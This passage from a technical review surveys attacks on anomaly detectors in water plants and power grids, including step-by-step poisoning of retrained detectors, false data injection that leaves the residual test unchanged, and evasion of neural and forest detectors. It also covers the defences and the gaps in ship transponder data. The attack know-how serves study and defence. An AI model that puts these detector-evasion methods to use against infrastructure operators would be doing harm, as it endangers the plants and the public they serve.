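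Retraining also lets attackers change what counts as normal. A patient attacker can do this even if the model is retrained only on data that raised no alert. In a simplified, invented example, a tank's level runs from −0.5 (empty) to 0.5 (full), and the detector raises an alert when a reading is more than 0.2 from the value the model predicts. The tank stands at 0.4. The attacker wants the sensor to report −0.4, so that the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. That reading would raise an alert because it is 0.8 below the predicted 0.4, so the attacker first reports 0.25. The error of 0.15 raises no alert, the reading enters the training data, and the retrained model now predicts 0.25. After four such rounds, each lowering the reading by 0.15, the model predicts −0.20, and a reading of −0.40 no longer raises an alert. If the threshold and the step are both halved, the attacker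 needs ten rounds.

### Poisoning a water plant's detector

Kravchik and colleagues tested this kind of attack on an autoencoder trained on SWaT data. They score each moment by the largest error at any sensor, and the detector raises an alert only if the score stays above the threshold $\tau$ for a whole window of $W$ steps:

$$\min_{k=t-W,\dots,t}\ \max_i\left|\hat{y}_{k,i}-y_{k,i}\right|>\tau$$

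The attacker controls a sensor in the field, perhaps by reprogramming it or by sending false values over its cable. The false reading therefore reaches the controller as well as the detector, which makes the attacker's task harder than in the concealment attacks on water plants. But the attacker knows the model's parameters and the retraining schedule. Kravchik and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that state-sponsored groups commonly attack such plants.

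Formally, the attacker looks for a set of poisoned sequences $D_p$ that minimises the retrained model's error on the planned attack $Y^a$:

$$\min_{D_p} L(Y^a,w^*)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*=\arg\min_w \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\,w)$$

Here $D_{tr}$ is the genuine training data and $w^*$ are the model's parameters after retraining. The poisoned sequences and clean data must not raise an alert. Each candidate sequence changes the model, so the attacker has to retrain a copy of the model to see the effect.

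The researchers tried two ways of finding the poisoned sequences. Interpolation takes a step from normal data towards the planned attack, shortens the step if it raises an alert, and lengthens it again after a success. The back-gradient method runs the training updates backwards to calculate how a small change in a sequence would alter the final model.

The SWaT test used seven attacks that forge a water level. Each model covered only three or four signals, and the attacker could forge one of them. The table lists the number of poisoned sequences needed by interpolation, then by the back-gradient method, with a limit of 300 iterations. Each length is the number of time steps that the model reconstructs at once.

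| SWaT attack | Threshold | Length 2 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (level rises slowly) | 0.1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 11 | 8 / 9 |
| 7 (jump) | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 6 / 21 | 15 / 11 |
| 16 (level falls slowly) | 0.1 | 3 / 1 | failed / failed | failed / failed | failed / failed |
| 31 (jump) | 0.1 | 11 / failed | 31 / failed | 29 / failed | 39 / failed |
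| 32 (jump) | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 10 |
| 33 (jump) | 0.2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 6 | 11 / 9 | 19 / failed |
| 36 (jump) | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 4 | 35 / 8 | 32 / 9 |

A single poisoned sequence was often enough to hide an attack from a model that reconstructs two time steps. Longer sequences helped the defender because each reading then appears in many overlapping windows, and a forged value has to fit all of them. The threshold mattered at least as much. At a threshold of 0.2, one or two poisoned sequences hid attack 16 at every sequence length, but at 0.1 neither poisoning method could hide it from a model that reconstructs ten steps or more. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could be lowered to 0.05, a quarter of their default, without causing false alarms on SWaT.

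Each poisoned sequence also has to cover at least one full cycle of the signal. In a companion test on artificial sine waves, each poisoned sequence lasted two cycles, while the whole training set lasted twenty. Large changes often required several times as much poisoned data as there was training data. The researchers think this provides some built-in robustness, because over such a long period the plant's own drift may undo the poisoning or an operator may notice it.

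Ten months earlier, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), by two of the same researchers, had reached the opposite conclusion. It used the same two kinds of algorithm and also assumed an attacker with full knowledge, but reported that the autoencoder withstood poisoning for all ten relevant SWaT attacks. The later paper doesn't cite this result. The later paper's small models and loose default threshold probably favoured the attacker, and its attacks' failures at the tighter threshold suggest how a change in settings could reverse the result. Calling this detector vulnerable or robust could therefore mislead unless the settings are given.

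Both papers used recorded data, in which the plant can't respond to the forged values. In a running plant, the controller would act on those values and other sensors would register the change. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, therefore added a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, that reacts to the poisoned readings. They argue that such reactions can make the poisoned data easier to detect and the attack less effective. They needed two more neural networks to adapt their method to a changing process.

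### How far forged points can move the centre

If a detector is simple enough, the amount of forged data an attacker needs can be calculated. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that averages $n$ normal data points to get a centre and accepts any new point within a radius $r$ of it. Each accepted point is then included in the average. The attacker wants the detector to accept a point that is initially more than $r$ from the centre, and can add data but not change existing data.

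The best forged point lies on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the target. If the detector keeps all its data, the first forged point is one of $n+1$ and moves the centre by $r/(n+1)$. The edge moves along with the centre, so the attacker can place the next point slightly farther out, which moves the centre by another $r/(n+2)$. After $m$ points, the shift $D$, measured in radii, is

$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n+k}\le\int_{n}^{n+m}\frac{dx}{x}=\ln\left(1+\frac{m}{n}\right)$$

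Solving for $m$ gives $m\ge n(e^{D}-1)$, so the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance. For $n=1{,}000$ and a shift of one radius, that is about 1,718 points. (Adding up the fractions one by one gives 1,720.)

But a detector that never discards old points adapts more and more slowly to real changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining. With a fixed window of $n$ points, the detector must remove an old point whenever a new one arrives. If it picks that point at random, each forged point moves the centre by $r/n$ on average, however many came before it. After $m$ forged points, the shift measured in radii is then $D=m/n$, and moving the centre by one radius takes about 1,000 forged points.

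| Shift of the centre | $n=1{,}000$, all data kept | $n=1{,}000$, fixed window | $n=100$, all data kept | $n=100$, fixed window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 | 172 | 100 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 | 639 | 200 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 | 1,909 | 300 |

Dropping the oldest point, probably the most natural rule, looks even worse, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent to the other rules. The genuine points it removes lie around the original centre, behind the current one, so removing them pushes the average further forward. If they average out at the original centre, the shift is $(1+1/n)^m-1$, and about 693 forged points move the centre by one radius.

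All these counts assume that the attacker supplies every new point. Suppose instead that a share $\nu$ of the new points is forged. Each forged point pulls the centre forward by $r/n$, while the genuine points pull it back in proportion to how far it has moved. The two pulls balance when $\nu=(1-\nu)D$, so the expected shift never exceeds

$$D_{\max}=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

The maximum distance an attacker can move the detector's centre, measured in radii, equals the number of forged points per genuine point. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move it by at most 0.053 radii, even with unlimited time.

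Kloft and Laskov tested the limit on real web traffic and 20 classes of exploit. The exploits lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so by the formula an attacker would need to send 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. For one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. These distances are small, though, and when the attacker controlled all new data, forged points amounting to at most 35% of a 250-point training set were enough for every exploit.

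Sparse data help the attacker in both calculations. When $n$ is small, each forged point moves the centre further: by a thousandth of a radius if $n=1{,}000$, but by a fortieth if $n=40$. Fewer genuine points also pull the centre back less. In an invented example, an attacker adds 20 forged position reports a week to the training data of a ship detector. The shift can't exceed 0.02 radii in a busy strait with 1,000 genuine reports a week, but the limit is 0.5 radii in a remote area where satellites pick up only 40. A ship that withholds its own genuine reports while sending forged ones would further raise the ratio of forged to genuine reports.

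None of these counts applies to the SWaT detector, because it is an autoencoder and its normal region is not a ball. But the attack works the same way, with the attacker advancing in steps that the current model accepts.

### Contaminated data and robust detectors

Training data can also be corrupted without a carefully calculated attack, for instance when someone exports a plant's archive and mislabels a period when an intruder was active. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* measures the effect by adding attack readings from SWaT to the normal training data, in amounts of 1% to 10%. The table gives the F1 of eight of the paper's eleven detectors after clean training, and the largest drop in F1 at any contamination level.

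| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM autoencoder | reconstruction error over 30 time steps | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | how isolated a reading is compared with its neighbours | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Autoencoder | reconstruction error at one moment | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.85 | 0.65 |
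| One-class SVM | position relative to a learned boundary | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | reconstruction error from a few linear patterns | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | how few random splits isolate a reading | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | distance from a centre computed without outliers | 0.73 | 0.13 |

At 1% random contamination, the nearest-neighbour detector had already dropped from 0.85 to 0.34, because five attack readings in the training set are enough to make a similar attack look close to normal. PCA summarises the whole data set, so a few hundred odd readings barely change the patterns it finds. The test probably exaggerates this contrast. For most of the detectors, the researchers split the recording at random, so readings from seconds apart in the same attack could end up in both the training and test data.

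PCA was more robust to forged data than the plain autoencoder, but with clean training data it missed 31% of the attack readings, while the autoencoder missed 20%. The minimum covariance determinant is designed to ignore outliers, but its F1 started lower than PCA's and fell further when the training set included forged data.

PCA's good result also applies only to haphazard contamination. Rubinstein and colleagues showed in *ANTIDOTE* (2009) that deliberate poisoning can distort PCA-based detectors. In the SWaT comparison, the researchers reset every threshold after the contamination using clean, labelled data, which an operator with a corrupted archive may not have.

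An attacker can also use poisoning to plant a backdoor. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes a competition to find such backdoors in models that forecast spacecraft telemetry. The organisers added pairs of identical patterns, each 75 samples long, to the training data at regular intervals. The model learned that the first pattern predicts the second, so when the pattern appears in live data, the model forecasts a copy of it. These models only forecast, but in a detector that scores forecasting errors, an attacker could use the same trick to make a forged second pattern look expected. Testing on clean validation data wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because those data don't contain the trigger.

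### What the defences cost

The defences against gradual poisoning with the fewest drawbacks are a tighter threshold and longer sequences. On SWaT, lengthening the sequences from one time step to thirty lowered the F1 for all attacks only from 0.846 to 0.828. A tight threshold may cause more problems in daily use than in that test, since a few days of recording contain little of the drift that makes retraining necessary.

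Kravchik and colleagues also ran two autoencoders side by side, one reconstructing 2 time steps and the other 22, and counted an alert from either. On the sine waves, a forged change of 0.5 took 8 poisoned sequences against the short model alone, 5 against the long one, and 62 against the pair, which is over six times the length of the training set. They tested the pair only with interpolation and on artificial data.

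An operator can also vet new data in batches before the detector learns from them. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back the data for, say, 24 hours and estimating the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds a limit, the operator restores a safe earlier model and switches off the updates. This works because a shifted centre leaves some genuine points outside the ball, which raises the false alarm rate. With a limit of 0.5% and an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, the bound on the shift is 0.058 radii, slightly above the 0.053 that holds when the detector accepts every genuine point.

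However, a real change in the plant also raises the false alarm rate, so the rule would stop the updates just when the detector needs them. An attacker could also trigger the stop with junk data to keep the model out of date.

A limit on how far each update may move the model has a similar drawback. If an operator lets the centre move by at most 0.05 radii a week, a forger needs at least 20 weeks to move it by one radius, but the detector also takes ten weeks to catch up when a new pump shifts normal operation by half a radius overnight. The forger can still move the centre as far as needed eventually, because the limit applies to each update and not to the total movement.

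To limit the total change across updates, the operator has to keep a frozen reference model, trained once on data that engineers have checked, and compare each retrained model with it. Slow poisoning should show up as a growing gap from the reference, even if no single update looks odd. *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data* (Rowe, Lipow and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related check for ship data, which is to run several models trained on trusted data and treat frequent disagreement as suspicious. The paper's experiments altered the inputs to trained ship-type classifiers, so they don't show how well this second check would catch poisoning.

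Genuine drift, like forged training data, moves an updated model away from the reference model. If the operator rejects every update that differs too much from the reference, the model stops adapting and the false alarms return. If the operator instead makes a recent model the new reference, any poisoning in that model becomes part of the standard for later updates. The readings alone may not show whether drift or forgery caused the change, so an engineer would need evidence that the forger can't alter, such as a maintenance record of a pump replacement or a tank level measured by hand.

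## Forged and missing measurements in power grids

The readings in a power grid obey equations simple enough that researchers can calculate which forgeries a detector will miss, at least for the standard test that control centres run on their meters. For a water plant's detector, they had to find this out by experiment. The grid equations also show how a missing meter makes forgeries harder to detect. A reading can expose a forgery elsewhere only if it is redundant, meaning that the other meters already determine what it should be, and each meter that drops out removes some of that redundancy.

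### State estimation and the residual test

A control centre receives readings from meters on the lines and at the buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Operators also need to know things no meter shows, such as whether the grid would survive losing a generator, so they run a state estimator. This program finds the grid state that best fits all the readings. In the simplest model, the state is a list of voltage angles, one per bus, and the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends.

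Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, work with this linear model, which engineers call the DC model:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ holds the $m$ readings, $x$ the $n$ unknown angles and $e$ the meter errors. The matrix $H$ follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. One bus serves as the reference with angle zero, so a grid of 300 buses has 299 unknown angles. The estimator gives accurate meters more weight through a diagonal matrix $W$ and computes

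$$\hat{x} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz$$

The residual $z - H\hat{x}$ is the part of the readings that no set of angles can explain. The control centre suspects bad data when $\|z-H\hat{x}\|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the meter errors are normally distributed, engineers can use a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom to calculate the $\tau$ that gives a chosen false alarm rate. The residual is a reconstruction error, like the autoencoder's score in the tank example, but here engineers supply the regularities through $H$.

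In an invented example, identical lines join three buses in a triangle. Bus 1 is the reference, and buses 2 and 3 have angles $t_2$ and $t_3$. In suitable units, meter 1 reads the flow from bus 1 to bus 2, which is $-t_2$. Meter 2 reads the flow from bus 1 to bus 3, which is $-t_3$, and meter 3 reads the flow from bus 2 to bus 3, which is $t_2-t_3$:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

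Error-free readings satisfy $z_1-z_2+z_3=0$ whatever the angles are. This is the only check the operator has, because there are three meters and two unknowns. The table ignores meter errors.

| What happens | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimated $t_2$, $t_3$ | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True readings | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20, −0.30 | 0 |
| Forger changes meters 1 and 3 together | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10, −0.30 | 0 |
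| Forger changes meter 3 alone | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.17, −0.33 | 0.058 |
| Forger changes meter 3 alone, meter 2 missing | 0.20 | none | 0.20 | −0.20, −0.40 | 0 |
| No forgery, but loads have changed and meter 3 reports late | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.23, −0.37 | 0.058 |

When the forger raises only meter 3's reading by 0.1, the readings no longer add up around the triangle. Least squares spreads the mismatch of 0.1 equally over the three meters, so the residual has length $0.1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.058. If each meter has a standard error of 0.01, a threshold of about 0.020 gives a false alarm rate of 5%, and this forgery will almost certainly raise an alert. The operator still can't tell which meter is wrong, because all three readings differ from their fitted values by the same amount, about 0.033.

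The change $(-0.1, 0, 0.1)$ keeps the sum at zero. It equals $Hc$ for $c=(0.1, 0)$, so the forged readings are exactly what the meters would show if $t_2$ were 0.1 higher. Liu and colleagues proved that this works on any grid. If the forger adds $a = Hc$ to the readings, the estimate moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x}+c$, and

$$\|z+a-H(\hat{x}+c)\| = \|z-H\hat{x}+(a-Hc)\| = \|z-H\hat{x}\|$$

The residual doesn't change at all, however large $c$ is. Tightening the threshold therefore doesn't help.

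With meter 2 missing, only two readings remain to determine two angles. Some pair of angles always fits them perfectly, so any falsification of the remaining meters goes undetected, including the single-meter change that the full set of meters exposed. The same happens if meter 1 or meter 3 is missing instead. A late reading leaves the same residual of 0.058 as the single-meter forgery, so it raises a false alarm about a meter nobody tampered with.

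### How many meters a forger needs, and which to protect

A grid has $m-n$ independent checks of this kind, and each missing meter removes one, as long as the remaining meters still determine every angle. With one meter per line, each check corresponds to a loop in the grid. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks*, build a detector on these loop checks and note that a grid without loops has none.

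Liu and colleagues also proved that a forger who controls any $m-n+1$ meters can always construct an undetectable change. In the triangle, two meters are enough, or one if another is missing. An attacker could therefore block one meter and forge another without knowing anything about $H$, although the operator would notice that the blocked meter had stopped reporting.

On large grids, a forger can need far fewer than $m-n+1$ meters to make an undetectable change. A standard test grid with 300 buses has 1,122 meters, so the formula gives 824. When Liu and colleagues picked 30% of its meters at random, those meters were enough in about 60% of the trials. (On a grid with 118 buses, they were enough in about 10%.) A forger who looked for the weakest spot needed only four meters. That spot is probably a bus at the end of a single line, because its angle affects only the flow readings at the two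 ends of the line and the power readings at the bus and its neighbour. Putting a chosen error into one chosen angle took ten meters in most cases.

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba and colleagues, 2010) showed that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these forgeries. A basic set is a smallest set of meters that determines every angle, so it has $n$ members. A forger who can't touch the protected meters needs a $c$ that leaves all of their readings unchanged. Only $c=0$ does that when those meters determine every angle. Otherwise, the forger can shift an undetermined angle and adjust the unprotected meters to match.

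In the triangle, the operator has to protect two of the three meters, and any two will do. If only meter 1 is secure, the forger can still succeed by adding 0.1 to both of the others. On the 300-bus grid, the operator would have to protect at least 299 of the 1,122 meters, or 27%. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers a fast method for choosing which meters to protect, and another for placing secure phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly.

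A missing meter can also break this protection. Suppose meters 1 and 2 are secure and meter 1 fails. Meter 2 still determines $t_3$, but only the unprotected meter 3 now carries information about $t_2$, and a forger can set its reading to anything. The protected meters that are still reporting must determine every angle, so an operator who expects failures needs spare protected meters.

### What past data add

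The residual test checks only whether some state fits the readings at one moment. A learned detector can also check whether that state is usual. In the triangle, bus 2 at first receives 0.20 from bus 1 and sends 0.10 to bus 3, so its customers use 0.10. After the change $(-0.1, 0, 0.1)$, it appears to receive 0.10 and send 0.20, as though it were generating power. If bus 2 is a town without a power station, a detector trained on past loads could flag this state even though its residual is zero. But the forger could choose a smaller change, such as $(-0.01, 0, 0.01)$. The town would then appear to use 0.08 instead of 0.10, which is probably within its normal range.

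The accuracy that researchers report for such detectors is often high. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, trained a neural network on simulated data from a grid with 39 buses and 46 lines, using one flow reading per line. They had about 25,000 sets of readings, half of them falsified with $a=Hc$, and the network classified 98.3% correctly. (It learned from labelled forgeries, so it is a classifier and not an anomaly detector in the strict sense.)

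They then asked whether a forger could fool the network and the residual test together. The forger controlled 10, 13 or 15 randomly chosen meters. On this grid, $m-n+1$ is 9, so an undetectable change always existed. Starting from a falsification $a$, the forger looks for a further change $v$ that satisfies

$$Bv=0,\qquad B=H(H^TH)^{-1}H^T-I$$

The equation $Bv=0$ holds exactly when $v$ has the form $Hc$, so $a+v$ also passes the residual test. An ordinary attack on a neural network moves each input in the direction that increases the network's error fastest. Here the forger can choose changes this way only for as many meters as the equations leave free, and then has to calculate the changes at the other meters from $Bv=0$. In the triangle, a forger who controls meters 1 and 3 and lowers the reading at meter 1 by 0.02 has to raise the reading at meter 3 by 0.02. The forger repeats such steps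 until a network accepts the readings as normal.

A forger without access to the defender's network trains a substitute on similar data. A forger who also can't read the other meters fills in their readings with samples from past data and looks for one change that works across a chosen share of the samples. The table gives recall, the percentage of 1,000 falsified sets of readings that the defender's network still flagged.

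| What the forger has | 10 meters | 13 meters | 15 meters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network and all readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All readings, substitute network | 21.1 | 48.9 | 30.0 |
| The network, own meters' readings only | 0 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Substitute network, own meters' readings only | 14.4 | 4.3 | 28.1 |

The forger with the least information evaded the network at least 72% of the time, surprisingly more often than the forger who could read every meter. This is probably because the better-informed forger stops as soon as the substitute network accepts the readings, which may leave them just inside that network's boundary but outside the defender's. The less-informed forger has to find a change that works for many possible readings, so its forgeries end up with more margin. They took 0.13 to 0.21 seconds to compute on average, which is fast enough to fit between grid meter reports,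 typically sent every 2 to 4 seconds.

Li, Yang and colleagues also tried the autoencoder method that Erba and colleagues used on water plants. The network flagged none of the resulting forgeries, but over 90% of them broke the grid's equations, so the residual test would have removed those. Operators therefore benefit from running both tests. The main results come from one simulated grid and two fairly small networks. The forger's training data came from the same simulation as the defender's, so the substitute network probably matched the defender's more closely than a real forger could expect. The network also classified each moment separately, without using the order of events.

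Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, found the same weakness in a random forest, which combines the votes of 300 decision trees. They trained it on 1,200 normal and 1,200 forged states of a 14-bus grid. The forger tried random variations of $c$, kept the one the forest rated least suspicious, and repeated this for eight rounds. The detector's F1, averaged over the normal and forged classes, fell from 0.97 to 0.33. If both classes are equally large, a detector that never raised an alert would also score 0.33.

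Detectors can score lower than reported even when no attacker tries to evade them. On recordings from another testbed, Hoque and colleagues got an F1 of 0.96 when they shuffled the data before splitting them into training and test sets. The score fell to 0.88 when they trained on earlier data and tested on later data, and to 0.80 on the last quarter of the recording. The F1 scores of four other types of model fell by 0.05 to 0.12 in the same comparison. Shuffling puts near-copies of the test data into the training set, as the random splits did in the SWaT contamination test.

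### Forged readings when meters are missing

Hoque and colleagues also ran their attack on the 14-bus grid with some lines unmetered. The detector scored an F1 of 0.89 before the attack, and the forger cut its recall to 0.26. Retraining it on forgeries of this type, including successful ones, raised recall to 0.53 but lowered the F1 on unattacked data to 0.84. In this run the forger also had to keep a set error in one target angle, so missing meters aren't the only difference from the earlier test.

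*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of missing meters. Its forger looks for changes in the angles that barely alter the readings, so that a 5% error in the state can be masked by meter noise. Its detector learns from past readings the directions in which normal data vary, then scores the part of a new reading that lies outside them. Neither the forger nor the defender can use the missing meters.

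On the 14-bus grid, which has 20 lines, F1 fell by less than 0.2 with up to five meters missing. With ten missing, it averaged slightly below 0.71. Detection was weakest at roughly the point where the forgery distorted the estimated state most, which was also at about ten missing meters. On the 118-bus grid, F1 fell by less than 0.2 with fewer than 135 meters missing.

Li, Xiao and colleagues attribute the larger grid's tolerance to its greater redundancy, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the 118-bus grid also has one meter per line, 135 missing meters leave 51 readings for 117 unknown angles, too few for the state estimator to determine the grid's state. The detector must then be reacting mainly to how unusual the remaining readings are compared with past data. This is useful, but only to the extent that a forger fails to imitate that data.

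The study reports F1 but no separate false alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether missing meters make the detector overlook more forgeries, raise more false alarms, or both.

With all meters working, the same study compared four learned detectors on this forgery. An isolation forest failed on every grid. A forecasting network (LSTM) and a transformer did well on the 14-bus grid, but on larger grids they raised false alarms after the attack. An autoencoder did well on larger grids but did not respond on the smallest. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing detector, but the reversal between grids suggests that results from one test grid may not hold on another.

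### Forgeries that grow slowly

A detector can also check how quickly the estimated state changes. Hoque and colleagues tested this with the full AC model, in which the readings also depend on voltages and reactive power, and a nonlinear function $h$ replaces the matrix $H$. Their forger picks a false state $x_a$ and adds $h(x_a)-h(x)$ to the readings, which leaves the residual unchanged, as in the DC case. The forger then moves the false state away from the true one by a small angle at each step.

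The first of the two tests predicts the next state from the recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. A forger who changes the data slowly evades it because the trend adapts to the false data, much as a retrained detector adapts to gradual poisoning. The second test relies on normal states varying in only a few patterns, since loads across a grid tend to move in similar ways and the grid's physics ties the buses together. On the 118-bus grid, eight patterns were enough to describe 235 unknowns. Its score is the distance of the estimated state from those patterns, so it depends on the size of the false shift, not its speed.

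At 0.02 degrees per step, the trend test caught 14% of the forgeries and the pattern test caught 48%. At 0.05 degrees per step and above, the pattern test caught all of them. The researchers aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%. On separate normal data, the rate was 6.7% for the trend test and 1.1% for the pattern test, so the trend test's 14% is not far above what it would flag with no attack. A forger could still evade the pattern test by shifting several buses together so that the false state follows the usual patterns, but this takes more knowledge and more meters.

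Past data can also limit the damage from a forgery. *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025) describes an estimator that reduced the error in the estimated grid state by over 70% under false data injection. The tests covered grids of 30 to more than 3,000 buses. An operator using such an estimator would have a more accurate estimate to act on even before anyone had traced the forged meters.

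### How much the attacker has to know

To forge measurements this way, an attacker must know $H$ and alter the right meters at the right moment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this seems implausible, because power companies usually keep the configuration of their grids secret and the meters and their data are hard to get at. But they note that the secrecy is incomplete, since a commercial mapping system listed every power plant, major substation and high-voltage line in North America. However, $H$ also depends on the electrical properties of the lines, which a map doesn't give.

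If the owner of the line between buses 1 and 2 has rebuilt it with half its former reactance (its opposition to alternating current), error-free readings satisfy $0.5z_1-z_2+z_3=0$. A forger who still uses the old $H$ and adds $(-0.1, 0, 0.1)$ to the readings creates a mismatch of 0.05 and a residual of about 0.033. This is above the earlier threshold of 0.020, so the forgery would probably raise an alert. The DC model is also an approximation, and *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) concludes that forgers who rely on it are more likely to trigger bad-data detection. The danger to a control centre that runs an AC estimator is therefore smaller than the proof for $a=Hc$ implies.

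Other results weaken the objection. *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation* (Margossian, Sayed and colleagues, 2019) proves that a forger who knows only one section of the grid can still carry out an undetectable attack there. A forger may also be able to learn the equations from recorded readings. For example, anyone who records the three meters in the triangle for a day will find, without seeing a map, that $z_1-z_2+z_3$ stays close to zero.

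The forger learns only an approximation this way, which leaves a detectable trace in the forgery. Li, Xiao and colleagues show in their null-space study that the size of this trace is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise in the forger's recordings and $t$ is the number of recorded moments, so four times as much data halves it. A forger who knows $H$ exactly leaves no such trace, which limits the forgeries their detector can catch.

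At least one published attack of this kind is unconvincing. In the cycle-space paper, Li, Xiao and colleagues train an autoencoder on past readings and then enlarge the part of each new reading that it fails to reconstruct. They argue that this leaves the residual unchanged, but that appears to be wrong. A good autoencoder fails to reconstruct the part of a reading that no set of angles explains, and the residual measures that part. Enlarging it should raise the residual and hardly change the estimated angles.

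An autoencoder's smooth output can reveal a forgery, because real readings contain meter noise. In the triangle, the sum $z_1-z_2+z_3$ should vary by about 0.017. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) reports that forgeries which fit the measurements closely tend to lose this noise, leaving an unusually small residual. An operator could catch them by setting a lower threshold as well as an upper one, at least until forgers learn to add noise back.

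A forger's access is harder to judge than a forger's knowledge. The four meters at the weakest spot would typically sit in two substations, a modest target for a well-equipped intruder. The attacks on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016 showed that intruders can get far enough into a grid's computers to cause blackouts, but not that anyone has forged a consistent set of readings. Protecting a basic set of meters works even against a forger who knows $H$ perfectly, provided the protected meters keep reporting, so an operator who does this doesn't have to settle the question of access.

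## Telling switched-off ship transponders from poor satellite reception

When a fishing vessel on the high seas goes silent, it may have switched off its AIS transponder, or it may be sailing where no receiver can pick up its signal. The transponder may broadcast every few seconds, but hours can pass before a satellite receives a message. By contrast, a control centre notices when a grid meter stops reporting, because the meter sits in a known place and reports on a schedule.

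*Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) presents the first global data set that tries to separate switched-off transponders from poor satellite reception in commercial fishing. The study started with more than 28 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2019, about 3.7 billion of them from fishing vessels. The satellite companies Spire and Orbcomm collected the messages, and Global Fishing Watch, an international nonprofit that tracks fishing fleets, supplied them.

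### Mapping reception

To judge whether a gap in a ship's messages comes from a switched-off transponder or poor reception, an analyst has to know how often satellites normally receive messages from ships in the same area. Welch and colleagues divided the ocean into one-degree cells (about 60 nautical miles from north to south) and calculated the average number of messages received per vessel per day in each. They made separate maps for class A transponders, which large ships carry, and class B transponders, which are common on fishing vessels and transmit less often. They then estimated reception on a finer, quarter-degree grid using a radial basis function, a formula that fills in values between known points based on the distance to those points.

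Averaging per vessel matters because the total number of messages can be misleading. If satellites receive 4 messages a day from each of 500 ships in a busy lane, they collect 2,000 a day. If they receive 40 a day from each of 10 ships in a quiet stretch of ocean, they collect only 400, yet a gap in one ship's messages is far more surprising there. Reception in the busy lane can be poor because messages from many ships interfere with each other at the satellite, as Global Fishing Watch's *Datasets and Code* explains.

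### What twelve silent hours are worth

Suppose satellites have a 0.3 chance of receiving a signal from a transmitting ship in any given hour. The chance that they receive nothing for 12 hours is $0.7^{12}$, or 0.014. If the hourly chance is 0.05, the chance of a 12-hour gap is $0.95^{12}$, or 0.54, so a gap that long is more likely than not even when the ship's transponder is on.

The probability that a silent ship has switched off also depends on how many ships do so. If a share $q$ of ships switch off for the whole period of $L$ hours, and $p$ is the hourly chance of hearing an active ship, Bayes' rule gives

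$$P(\text{off}\mid\text{silent})=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-p)^L}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 ships (1%) switch off their transponders. Where satellite coverage is good, about 137 of the other 9,900 are also silent by chance, so 42% of the silences are deliberate. Where coverage is poor, about 5,350 of the others are silent by chance, and the deliberate share falls to 2%.

| Hourly chance of hearing an active ship | Length of silence | Chance of that silence if the ship is transmitting | Chance it is deliberate if 1% switch off | Chance it is deliberate if 10% switch off |
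| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 12 hours | 0.014 | 42% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 24 hours | 0.0002 | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 12 hours | 0.54 | 2% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 24 hours | 0.29 | 3% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 83 hours | 0.014 | 42% | 89% |

About three and a half days of silence from a ship in the poorly covered water is as strong a sign of a switched-off transponder as 12 hours of silence in the well-covered water.

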